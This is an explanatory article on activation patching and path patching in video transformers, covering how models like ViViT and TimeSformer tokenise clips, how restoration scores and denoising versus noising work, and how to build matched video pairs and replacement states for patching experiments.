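# Activation Patching and Path Patching in Video Transformers

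## What a video transformer computes and where it can be changed

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Path patching restricts the change to one route between two components. Most research with these techniques concerns language models, but some applies them to video transformers, which classify the action in a clip, learn from unlabelled footage, or answer questions about what a video shows.

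A video transformer turns a clip into a long list of vectors, passes the list through a stack of blocks, and takes its answer from one or more of the output vectors. A patching experiment changes intermediate values in this process, so its result depends on what the blocks compute and which output vectors the model uses for its answer.

### From pixels to tokens

*ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of video classifiers made entirely of transformer layers. The base-size model, ViViT-B, takes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, using every second frame of the video. At 25 frames per second, the input covers about two and a half seconds.

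The model first cuts this volume into tubelets, blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and 2 frames deep that do not overlap. For a clip of $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels and tubelets of size $t \times h \times w$, the count is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{t} \right\rfloor \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H}{h} \right\rfloor \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{W}{w} \right\rfloor = 16 \cdot 14 \cdot 14 = 3{,}136.$$

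With three colour channels, one tubelet holds 1,536 numbers. A learned linear map turns them into a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a learned vector that encodes the tubelet's position, because attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. It also puts a classification token at the front of the list, bringing the total to 3,137 tokens. The classification token starts out the same for every clip and gathers the information the classifier uses.

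Some models cut up single frames instead. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) proposed TimeSformer, which takes 8 frames and makes 196 tokens from each. A tubelet, by contrast, merges two neighbouring frames before the first block runs, so no intervention on tokens can separate those two frames, and a single input token may already contain some information about fast motion.

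### One block, and the logit at the end

ViViT-B has 12 blocks. Write $z^{\ell}$ for the list of tokens that enters block $\ell$. The block makes two additions to it:

$$y^{\ell} = z^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{\ell})), \qquad z^{\ell+1} = y^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(y^{\ell})).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The residual stream is the running vector at one token position, to which every component adds its output.

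Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each of the 12 attention heads in a block computes three shorter vectors for every token, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each 64 numbers long in ViViT-B. For the token at position $i$, the head compares its query with the keys of all tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

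An output matrix then maps the results of the 12 heads back to 768 numbers. Because this map is linear, its result equals a sum with one term per head. The MLP layer (two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them) works on each token separately. Leaving out constant bias terms, the final vector at position $i$ is therefore

$$z_i^{\text{final}} = z_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \Big( \sum_{a=1}^{12} h_i^{\ell,a} + m_i^{\ell} \Big),$$

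where $h_i^{\ell,a}$ is what head $a$ of block $\ell$ adds at that position and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP layer adds. This sum is what makes it sensible to replace one head's output and leave the rest alone. The terms are not independent, though: each component computes its output from the stream that earlier components have already altered.

After the last block, a linear classifier converts the final vector of the classification token into one score per class, called a logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the class probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) reports that, for a clip of a bowling strike, a ViViT-B produced a logit of 16.995 for "bowling" and 9.037 for the runner-up, "throwing ball". This gap of 7.96 means that the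 model assigned "bowling" nearly 2,900 times the probability of "throwing ball".

### Where the answer comes from

A classifier such as ViViT or TimeSformer computes its logits from the final state of one token, the classification token. In the last block of ViViT-B, the video tokens can influence the logits only through the keys and values that the classification token attends to. The attention and MLP outputs at the video positions in that block cannot affect the logits, so patching them has exactly zero effect, no matter how much information about the action they contain. Each TimeSformer block applies attention twice, first across time and then across space. In its last block, only the spatial attention and MLP outputs at the video positions have no effect on the logits, because the temporal attention output can still reach the classification token through spatial attention.

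Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled video and have no classes to predict. VideoMAE (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) learns by reconstructing the pixels of a clip after 90 to 95 per cent of its tokens have been removed. V-JEPA (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, 2024) learns to predict the encoder's own vectors for the missing regions. V-JEPA turns 16 frames into 1,568 tokens and has no classification token. To classify clips with a self-supervised encoder, researchers freeze it and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its final tokens.

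The simplest probe averages all tokens and applies a linear classifier. An attentive probe learns what to weight. With $s_i$ for the final token at position $i$, and a learned query $q$ and learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, the one that Bardes and colleagues used computes

$$\sum_{i} \frac{\exp(q^{\top} W_k s_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q^{\top} W_k s_j)} \, W_v s_i$$

and passes the result through a small MLP to the classifier. The choice has a large effect. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of short clips in 400 classes of human action, the same V-JEPA encoder reached 56.7 per cent with averaging and 73.7 per cent with the attentive probe. Later work uses both kinds. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) averages the tokens of V-JEPA 2 into a single vector per driving clip, whereas *V-JEPA 2* (2025) itself reports results from a probe of four transformer blocks, and *JFAA* (2026), an entry in a contest on anticipating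 kitchen actions, trains separate queries for the verb, the noun and the action.

An intervention on an encoder therefore tests the encoder together with its probe. If the probe averages 1,568 tokens, a change to one final token moves the average by 1/1,568 of that change. An attentive probe may give the same token a large weight or almost none. The result also depends on whether the probe stays fixed. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) removed attention heads from V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders and trained a new linear classifier after every removal. Their accuracy figures show how much a new classifier can still extract from the damaged encoder. If removing a head merely shifts all the vectors in a consistent way, the head would look unimportant under this procedure, even though removing it could ruin the predictions of a classifier trained beforehand.

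Video-language models answer in words. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) studies models in which a vision encoder turns each of 8 frames into 144 tokens. A language model receives these 1,152 video tokens, followed by the tokens of the question. At the last input token, it produces logits over a vocabulary, which it uses to begin its answer.

The language model uses causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Since the video comes before the question, the states of the video tokens inside the language model are the same for every question. The model can select the footage relevant to a question only later, when the question tokens or the last token attend to the video tokens. Causal attention also means that tokens of later frames can take in information from earlier frames, but not the reverse.

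### Where frames can meet

In ViViT's basic design, any token can attend to any other in every block. VideoMAE also uses this joint space-time attention. It takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Factorised designs reduce this by letting tokens attend across space and across time separately. Arnab and colleagues compared the joint design with three factorised ones, using the same tubelets for all four. Epic Kitchens, the second dataset in their comparison, consists of kitchen activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

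| Design | What a token attends to | How information reaches another place at another time | Kinetics-400 (%) | Epic Kitchens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attention | All tokens | Directly, in any block | 80.0 | 43.1 |
| Factorised encoder | Tokens of the same time step; a second encoder then compares one summary vector per time step | Only through the summaries, in the second encoder | 78.8 | 43.7 |
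| Factorised self-attention | In each block, first the same time step, then the same place | Through the new place at the old time | 77.4 | 39.1 |
| Factorised dot-product attention | The same time step in half of the heads, the same place in the other half | Through an intermediate token, over two blocks | 76.3 | 39.5 |

These restrictions rule out some mechanisms before any experiment. In the factorised encoder, the first encoder cannot compare time steps, so its heads cannot detect motion beyond what a single tubelet contains. In the dot-product design, half of the heads cannot move information between time steps.

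TimeSformer's version, divided attention, applies attention over time first and then over space. If a ball moves from one side of the picture to the other between two frames, a token at the ball's new position cannot attend to the old position in the earlier frame. The information has to pass through the old position in the later frame, or through the classification token, which every patch can attend to. The route through the classification token is easy to overlook when tracing a path. For the default 8-frame clip, each patch needs 206 comparisons per block with divided attention and 1,569 with joint attention. Such designs remain in use because of this saving. *MEM* (2026), a model for controlling robots, converts layers of an image encoder to video by separating attention over space from attention over time.

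A video transformer may be able to compare frames even if its task doesn't require it to. When Bertasius and colleagues removed attention across time, accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell only from 78.0 to 76.9 per cent. On Something-Something v2, where similar objects and backgrounds appear in every class and the model has to use motion to tell the classes apart, accuracy fell from 59.5 to 36.6 per cent. If someone patches a Kinetics classifier and finds no component that tracks change over time, the result may therefore reflect the dataset more than video transformers in general.

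### The places to intervene

The equations above offer four kinds of state to change, and they differ in how much a single change takes with it.

Overwriting the residual stream at one position after one block replaces both the original content of the tubelet and everything the blocks up to that point have added. ViViT-B has 3,137 positions and 12 blocks, which gives 37,644 such states. This intervention shows at which position and after which block information matters, but not which component put it there.

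An attention head's output is a narrower target. ViViT-B has 144 heads, and an experimenter can replace a head's output at all positions or at a few. Yang and colleagues, for instance, replaced each chosen head's output with its average over many clips and positions. The outputs of the model's 12 MLP layers can be replaced in a similar way. Yang and colleagues also set MLP outputs to zero, so that the layer left the token vectors in the residual stream unchanged. In either case, later components compute their outputs from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes the resulting changes in those outputs.

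The narrowest target is one attention connection, from one token to another in one head. Kim and colleagues cut connections by setting the score to minus infinity before the exponentials, which makes the weight zero. The remaining weights grow a little because they must still sum to one. A single head of ViViT-B has about 9.8 million connections and the whole model about 1.4 billion, so researchers block them in groups, such as all connections from one frame to the frames before it.

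### Why attention maps and probes are not enough

Looking at a network takes much less work than changing it. The usual ways to look are attention maps and probes. Attention maps display the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ over the picture. Probes can read out a frozen encoder, and they can also test any layer of any model for a given piece of information.

An attention map shows where a head takes its values from. It doesn't show how large those values are, what the output matrix does to them, or whether any later component is affected by the result. It also doesn't show information that stays at its position in the residual stream. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how language model researchers first treated clear attention patterns, such as a head linking verbs to their objects, as explanations, and later as hypotheses that need a causal test.

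The same caution applies to video. Chereddy describes one head as an outcome detector. Its attention follows the ball to the pins in a strike and settles on the gutter and the untouched pins in a miss. A head that simply followed the ball and the pins could produce much the same maps. More generally, Yang and colleagues tried to predict each head's importance from ten measurable properties, including how far its attention reaches in space and time. The predictions correlated only modestly with the importance they measured by removing heads.

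Probing has a different limitation, because it concerns how information is encoded rather than how it is used (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*). Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to between 85 and 95 per cent roughly a third of the way through the network. This shows the depth at which a linear classifier can extract the distinction, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

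A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason. Chereddy's probe separated the strike from the gutter ball with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer, but Chereddy calls this result misleading because there was only one video of each outcome, so any difference in the footage was enough to separate them. A failed probe does not prove that information is absent either, since averaging over tokens can hide it. Joseph and colleagues therefore ran attentive probes alongside the linear ones.

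An intervention changes one internal state while holding the input and weights fixed. If the output changes, that state affected it for that input. After probing, Joseph and colleagues disrupted the attention heads in the layers where the distinction appears. Performance on physics and temporal tasks dropped, while image classification largely held up. Their encoder doesn't produce answers, so the drop shows that the information a probe can read later in the network depends on those heads. In a classifier or a video-language model, the same experiment can use the model's own logits.

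## Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a run on a similar input, so the patch alters only what differs between the two runs. Replacing the output with zero or an average instead removes everything the head contributes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's internal states encode properties of the prompt such as its language, the kind of statement it makes and the landmark it names. Zeroing a state can disturb any of these, whereas overwriting it with the state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. For video, the pair could be two clips of the same hand and box, with the hand pushing the box left in one and right in the other.

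### The procedure

The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input differs from it in the feature that the experimenter wants to trace. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs of one model, followed by a comparison:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save the internal states of interest.
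2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record its output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input again. At the chosen point, overwrite one state with its saved clean value, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the output of the third run with the outputs of the first two.

If $M(x)$ is some measure of the output on input $x$, and $s(x)$ is the value of the chosen state on that input, the third run gives

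$$M_{\text{patched}} = M\big(x_{\text{corrupted}}\,;\; s := s(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

A series of patches can share one clean run and one corrupted run, but each patch also needs its own run. Testing all 144 heads of ViViT-B on one pair of clips therefore takes 146 runs. Testing the residual stream at every position after every block takes 37,646. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and refining them later. For video models, the open-source toolkit *Prisma* (2025) captures the activations of each layer in ViViT and V-JEPA.

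Each patched state needs a counterpart in the other run. For this reason, language model researchers often choose prompts with equal numbers of tokens. A video transformer with a fixed clip size always produces the same grid of tokens, so every position has a counterpart. Matching tokens cover the same part of the picture at the same point in the clip, but they may show different objects.

### The restoration score

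For a model that chooses between answers, a common measure is the logit difference. If $r$ is the right answer for the clean input and $r'$ the right answer for the corrupted one, then

$$M = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r').$$

It is positive when the model prefers $r$ and negative when it prefers $r'$. Some researchers use probabilities or other measures instead, which can change the result. The restoration score places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

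$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the measure, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean value.

Take an invented example. A video classifier tells "push left" from "push right". On the clean clip, the box moves left and the logit for "push left" is 4 higher than the logit for "push right". On the corrupted clip, the box moves right and the difference is −4. The experimenter runs the corrupted clip again with one head's output taken from the clean run, and the difference comes out at +2. The score is

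$$\frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75.$$

The patch has moved the logit difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value and changed the model's answer. The model now gives "push left" about 7 times the probability of "push right", compared with about 55 times in the clean run. A weaker patch that raised the difference from −4 to −1 would score 0.375, but the model would still answer "push right".

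Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the corrupted answer. A score above 1 can arise when two components oppose each other. Suppose head A contributes +6 to the logit difference in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, while head B contributes −2 and +2. The totals are again +4 and −4. Patching A alone gives 6 + 2 = 8, for a score of 1.5, because B keeps its corrupted value of +2, which supports the clean answer.

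The scores of different states aren't shares of a whole, so they don't have to add up to 1. Residual states at the same position after successive blocks can carry much the same information, so several of them may each score 0.75.

The formula also needs a clear gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. If the gap is close to zero, a tiny change in the output produces a huge score. Chereddy studied a ViViT that labels both the strike and the gutter ball "bowling", and measured recovery on the model's internal states instead of its logits.

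### Denoising and noising

The procedure above is denoising, which puts a clean state into the corrupted run and tests whether this restores the clean answer. Noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run and tests whether the clean answer remains. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, and use small logical circuits to explain why.

We can turn the push example into such a circuit. Suppose that component A outputs 1 if the hand moves left and 0 otherwise, and that component B does the same for the box. Both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. One possible network answers "push left" only if both signals are present, and another does so if either is present. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case in which the two contributions sum. With the same values of +4 and −4 as before,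 the three invented networks behave as follows.

| Network | Logit difference | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B (AND) | $8AB - 4$ | Stays at −4: nothing restored | Falls to −4: everything lost |
| Needs either A or B (OR) | $8(A + B - AB) - 4$ | Rises to +4: everything restored | Stays at +4: nothing lost |
| Adds A and B | $4(A + B) - 4$ | Rises to 0: half restored | Falls to 0: half lost |

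An experimenter who used only denoising would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the AND network. Using only noising would lead to the same mistake about the OR network. This happens because restoring A in the corrupted run and corrupting B in the clean run produce the same state, with A clean and B corrupted. In the OR network, this state yields the clean answer, so restoring A fully recovers that answer in a denoising experiment, while corrupting B has no effect in a noising experiment.

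Denoising tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, and noising tests whether that state is necessary to keep the answer in an otherwise clean run. Neither result implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a common overstatement, in which researchers call components *the* mechanism for a behaviour because patching them changed the output. Other components might also be sufficient, and the model might not need the patched ones. The paper recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards supporting such claims.

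Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the hypothetical example of a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's output, or only the embedding of "Peace", does nothing. Noising shows that the answer also depends on the head and the embeddings of both words, which denoising alone would miss.

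Chen and colleagues looked for such structures in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They searched for important connections between components using both noising and denoising. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

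These patterns match the predictions from the toy networks. Almost all the OR connections also came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components serve as backups for one another. But the sorting depends on the experimenters' choice to keep roughly equal numbers of connections from the two searches. If one search keeps many more, some additive connections end up in the AND or OR group by mistake.

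### How the site changes the question

Patching a residual state replaces the whole running sum at that position, whereas patching a head's output replaces only one term of it. If $y_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ in the corrupted run, just after the attention step of block $\ell$, then patching head $a$ turns it into

$$\tilde{y}_i^{\ell} = y_i^{\ell} + \big(h_{i,\text{clean}}^{\ell,a} - h_{i,\text{corrupted}}^{\ell,a}\big).$$

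The contributions of earlier blocks and the other heads keep their corrupted values. The same holds for an MLP layer, whose output enters the sum one step later.

If a head produces the same output for both clips, the difference in brackets is zero and so is the score, even if the model could not answer without that head. In the push example, a head that detects the presence of a hand would therefore score 0. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows formally that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, whereas the effect of removing it depends on its value on one input. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

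A high score shows that the head's output carries information that changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the head computed that information. The head produced its clean output from clean inputs, so it may only have passed on what earlier components computed.

Comparing sites can narrow down where the information in a residual state comes from. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison in the language model GPT-2 XL, using 1,000 factual statements, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle. Corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token regained up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs regained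 1.6. This suggests that the MLP layers supply much of the useful information there, which the residual patch alone could not have shown. The MLP result came from restoring several neighbouring layers together, so it does not measure the effect of a single layer.

Residual states can also contain information from other parts of the input. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer image transformer to count black shapes on a white grid. Their clean image contained two objects, A and B, and their corrupted image contained only A. They measured the logit difference between the answers "2" and "1".

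Patching the states at B's position changed the answer in both directions, but only in the early layers. Patching A's position changed the answer in the middle layers, which was more surprising because A looks the same in both images. Moving A's state from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the opposite patch changed it from 2 to 1. By then, attention had apparently brought information about the rest of the image to A's position. Patching the classification token changed the answer only in the final layers.

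The information at A's position was imprecise. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupted image had only one of them, restoring that object's state raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

A video transformer with joint attention can mix information across time in the same way. After a few blocks, a token from the first frames may contain information about the last ones. If patching that token restores the answer, the experimenter has found where the information is at that depth, which may be far from where it appears in the clip. Tokens in early blocks have mixed less, so their positions match the original footage more closely.

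Some patches restore the clean output no matter what the model has learned. Each block computes its output only from the tokens it receives. If an experimenter replaces the residual stream at all positions after any one block with its clean values, every later block receives exactly what it received in the clean run, so the score is 1. In ViViT, patching only the classification token after the last block also guarantees a score of 1, because the classifier uses nothing else. Such patches are useful for checking the code. To learn something about the model, the experimenter has to leave some of the corrupted information in place, for example by patching only some positions, or a single head's output at all positions.

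### Origins

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

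Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set the neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. This is activation patching, though the paper does not use that name. A researcher can run a network on the same input under any number of interventions, whereas a medical trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on gender bias as intervening on all of them.

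The restoration score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, provided both are differences in the same measure. With the averages from Meng and colleagues, the score for the residual state in layer 15 would be 8.7/18.6, or about 0.47.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the same operation for a stricter test. They called the operation an interchange intervention and credited it to work by Geiger from 2020. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a certain state in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis has to predict the exact output for every pair of inputs, whereas a restoration score only measures how far the output moves.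 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses such interventions to build a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated network.

Meng and colleagues called their version causal tracing. It is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run uses the original prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of its subject. Other researchers have since applied the name to denoising in general, so the term is ambiguous, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding it. Bereska and Gavves use "activation patching" more broadly, for any replacement of internal states, including with zeros, averages or random noise.

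## Choosing the pair of videos, the replacement and the measure

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of corrupted input determines which components an experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", for which three attention heads copy the missing name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when the corrupted prompt changed the second "John", but almost every method they tried found all three when it changed the two names in the first clause instead.

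If the first clip shows a hand pushing a box to the left, the choice of second clip determines what the pair tests. A clip of a push to the right tests where the model represents direction. A clip in which the hand misses the box tests for contact, and one in which a ball replaces the box tests for the object's identity.

Even standard corruptions of the same clip test different things. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tested two families of open video-language models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on short clips with the frames intact, shuffled, or replaced by copies of the first frame. On questions about speed, repeating the first frame lowered both families' accuracy by 11 percentage points, but shuffling lowered Molmo2's by only 5 points and Qwen3-VL's by only 1. Judging speed apparently takes several frames but hardly depends on their order, so patching between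 normal and shuffled clips to study speed would leave almost no accuracy gap to restore.

### Ways to make a pair

Two separate recordings both look natural, but they usually differ in background, lighting, camera angle and timing as well as in the feature under study. Chereddy's videos of a bowling strike and a gutter ball have this problem. Benchmarks of matched videos reduce it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes one such benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, which joins visually similar videos with opposite correct answers to the same question.

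In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of videos in which the earlier events differ and the last frames are identical. They matched backgrounds, viewpoints and unrelated objects as closely as their source videos allowed, and people inspected every pair. When they masked the deciding evidence, the share of pairs for which Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash got both answers right fell from 82.9 to 12.0 per cent. Masking an equal area elsewhere changed the result by at most 3.4 points in any of 23 configurations. Other differences between the clips are therefore rarely enough to answer the question, but they could still contribute to an answer, and patching would pick up that contribution.

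Because the two videos share an ending, the tokens of the shared frames are the same in both runs before the first block, and patching them there has no effect. If patching them in a later block does have an effect, attention must have brought information from the earlier events into them.

**Reversed frames.** Playing a clip backwards keeps every object and background, and for some questions it swaps the correct answer. *Causality Matters* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions of this kind. But reversal also makes many events implausible, such as smoke flowing back into a chimney. Rahman tested seven models on 95 reversed clips and found accuracy 19 to 33 points lower than on the originals. In six of the models, 59 to 75 per cent of the errors matched the correct answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37 per cent expected from random errors. For example, these models answered that a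 building was going up when the construction video was played in reverse.

A video-language model receives each frame's position in the sequence separately from its pixels. An experimenter who reverses the frames therefore has to decide whether each frame keeps its original position and any written timestamp, or takes new ones that match the reversed order. The choice can change the model's answer. Rahman gave Molmo2 8B reversed clips of one scene changing into another. The model reported the reversed event 78 per cent of the time when the positions followed the new order, but 15 per cent when each frame kept its original position, although the pixels were the same. The figures for Qwen3-VL 8B were 77 and 69 per cent.

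Shuffling a video's frames removes the order of events but also breaks continuous movement into jumps. In models that merge neighbouring frames into one token, it also changes what the tokens contain. Rahman tested this in Qwen3-VL, which merges frames in pairs, by comparing shuffled frames with shuffled output vectors from the vision encoder. Accuracy differed by less than one point, so the merging made little difference on the benchmark used.

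Freezing the video on one frame removes all motion, but it also removes everything that appears only in other frames. The choice of frame matters too because, as Rahman points out, the first frame can reveal which of two events came first, so a model may still answer a question about order correctly.

Mirroring a clip turns a push to the left into a push to the right without playing it backwards. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored still images for questions whose answer is "left" or "right". However, mirroring also moves everything off the centre line to the opposite side of the picture and makes any writing unreadable.

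**An edited or inpainted object.** Editing software can replace one object and leave the surrounding pixels alone. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) warn in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* that an image generator may also add artefacts, such as extra fingers on a hand. In video, the edit must also stay consistent from frame to frame, because the model might respond to flicker. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) compares tools that edit people's age, gender, beard or baldness in video. One of them, Tune-A-Video, made effective edits but was the worst at leaving everything else unchanged.

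A simulator can repeat a scene with the same camera, lighting and objects and change a single variable. This gives the closest control, and it is a natural way to make matched clips of physically possible and impossible events. But changing one variable still affects other parts of the video. A box pushed the other way casts its shadow elsewhere, uncovers a different part of the table and may hit another object later. These differences all result from the push, but the model could use any of them instead of the push's direction. Results from rendered clips may also not carry over to real footage.

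However the pair is made, the model has to respond differently to the two clips. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* keeps a mirrored pair only if the model answers correctly for both images. The same filter would leave 119 of the 350 pairs in *TwinPast* for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered both questions correctly in 34 per cent of them when given up to 64 frames per clip. The findings would then apply only to cases the model can already solve.

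### When the same token covers something else

When we copy a state to the same token index in another clip, we assume that the token at that index covers the same part of the scene at the same moment of the action in both clips. In text, a mismatch is easy to notice because an extra word makes one prompt longer. With a fixed video grid, both clips have the same number of tokens, so the code runs without error even if their contents do not line up.

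Suppose ViViT-B receives two clips of a rolling ball, which is red in the clean clip and blue in the corrupted one. The model has 16 time steps, 14 rows and 14 columns. If we leave out the classification token and count everything from zero, the token at time step $t$, row $r$ and column $c$ has the index

$$n = 196t + 14r + c.$$

In the clean clip, the ball fills the tubelet at time step 5, row 7 and column 4, which is token 1,082. For the corrupted clip, the camera stood slightly further left, so the ball appears 16 pixels further right, in token 1,083.

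Before the first block, copying token 1,082 from the clean run adds a red ball next to the blue one. Copying token 1,083 covers the blue ball with background, so no ball remains at this time step. Neither patch tests the effect of replacing a blue ball with a red one. Copying both tokens does, but it puts the red ball one column away from where the neighbouring time steps suggest it should be. Copying the clean state at position 1,082 into position 1,083 also creates a mismatch, because that state still carries the position vector for column 4.

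Differences in timing cause the same problem. One tubelet in ViViT-B covers four frames of the original video, or 0.16 seconds at 25 frames per second. If an action starts 0.16 seconds later in one clip than in the other, each moment of the action appears 196 token indices later.

Camera motion can misalign two clips that start out aligned. Frame sampling can misalign clips whose files match frame for frame, for example when the loading code chooses a random starting frame for each. Some models also use different numbers of frames for different clips. In Rahman's experiments on one benchmark, Molmo2 received between 5 and 72 frames per clip and Qwen3-VL between 2 and 35. Two clips of different lengths can then produce different numbers of tokens, and the tenth frame of one may show a different stage of the action from the tenth frame of the other.

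An experimenter can avoid much of the misalignment between the two clips by fixing the frame numbers, using a stationary camera, or making both clips from one recording. If some remains, patching a region large enough to contain the object in both clips is safer than patching single tokens, but it locates the information less precisely.

With shuffled clips, researchers must also choose whether to match states by slot or by frame. Matching by slot puts the clean state from each slot in the sequence into the same slot of the shuffled run, which restores the original order. Matching by frame gives each frame the state it had in the clean run but leaves it in its shuffled slot. If the vision encoder processes frames separately, matching by frame changes nothing before the first layer of the language model.

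Rahman gave each patched token the state it would have had in the unshuffled run. Patching all video tokens at the input of the language model's first layer restored normal accuracy exactly in five of seven models, as it had to, because the patch undid the shuffle before any layer of the language model had run. The two Qwen3-VL models stayed about 1.5 points short. Their vision encoder feeds additional image features into the first three layers, so shuffled information re-entered after the patch. Patching all three layers brought both models within one point of normal accuracy.

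### What to put in place of a state

A researcher can replace a state with its value from a matched input, with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from a run with random noise added to the input. Taking the state from a different input, matched or not, is often called resampling.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference between "push left" and "push right" on the clean clip, 3 on the corrupted clip and 4.5 on average over a dataset. If nothing else in the model responds to the change, replacing the head's clean output with zero lowers the difference by 5, replacing it with the corrupted output lowers it by 2, and replacing it with the average output lowers it by 0.5. All three results are correct, but each compares the head's clean output with a different replacement.

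Zero has no special meaning for most internal states, and later layers may never have received anything like it during training. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing a state with its average slightly more principled. In a video model, one can average over clips separately for each position, which keeps whatever is typical of that place and moment, or over all positions, which removes that as well. An average can still be a state that no real input produces. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between two inputs, partly because this tends to produce less unusual states.

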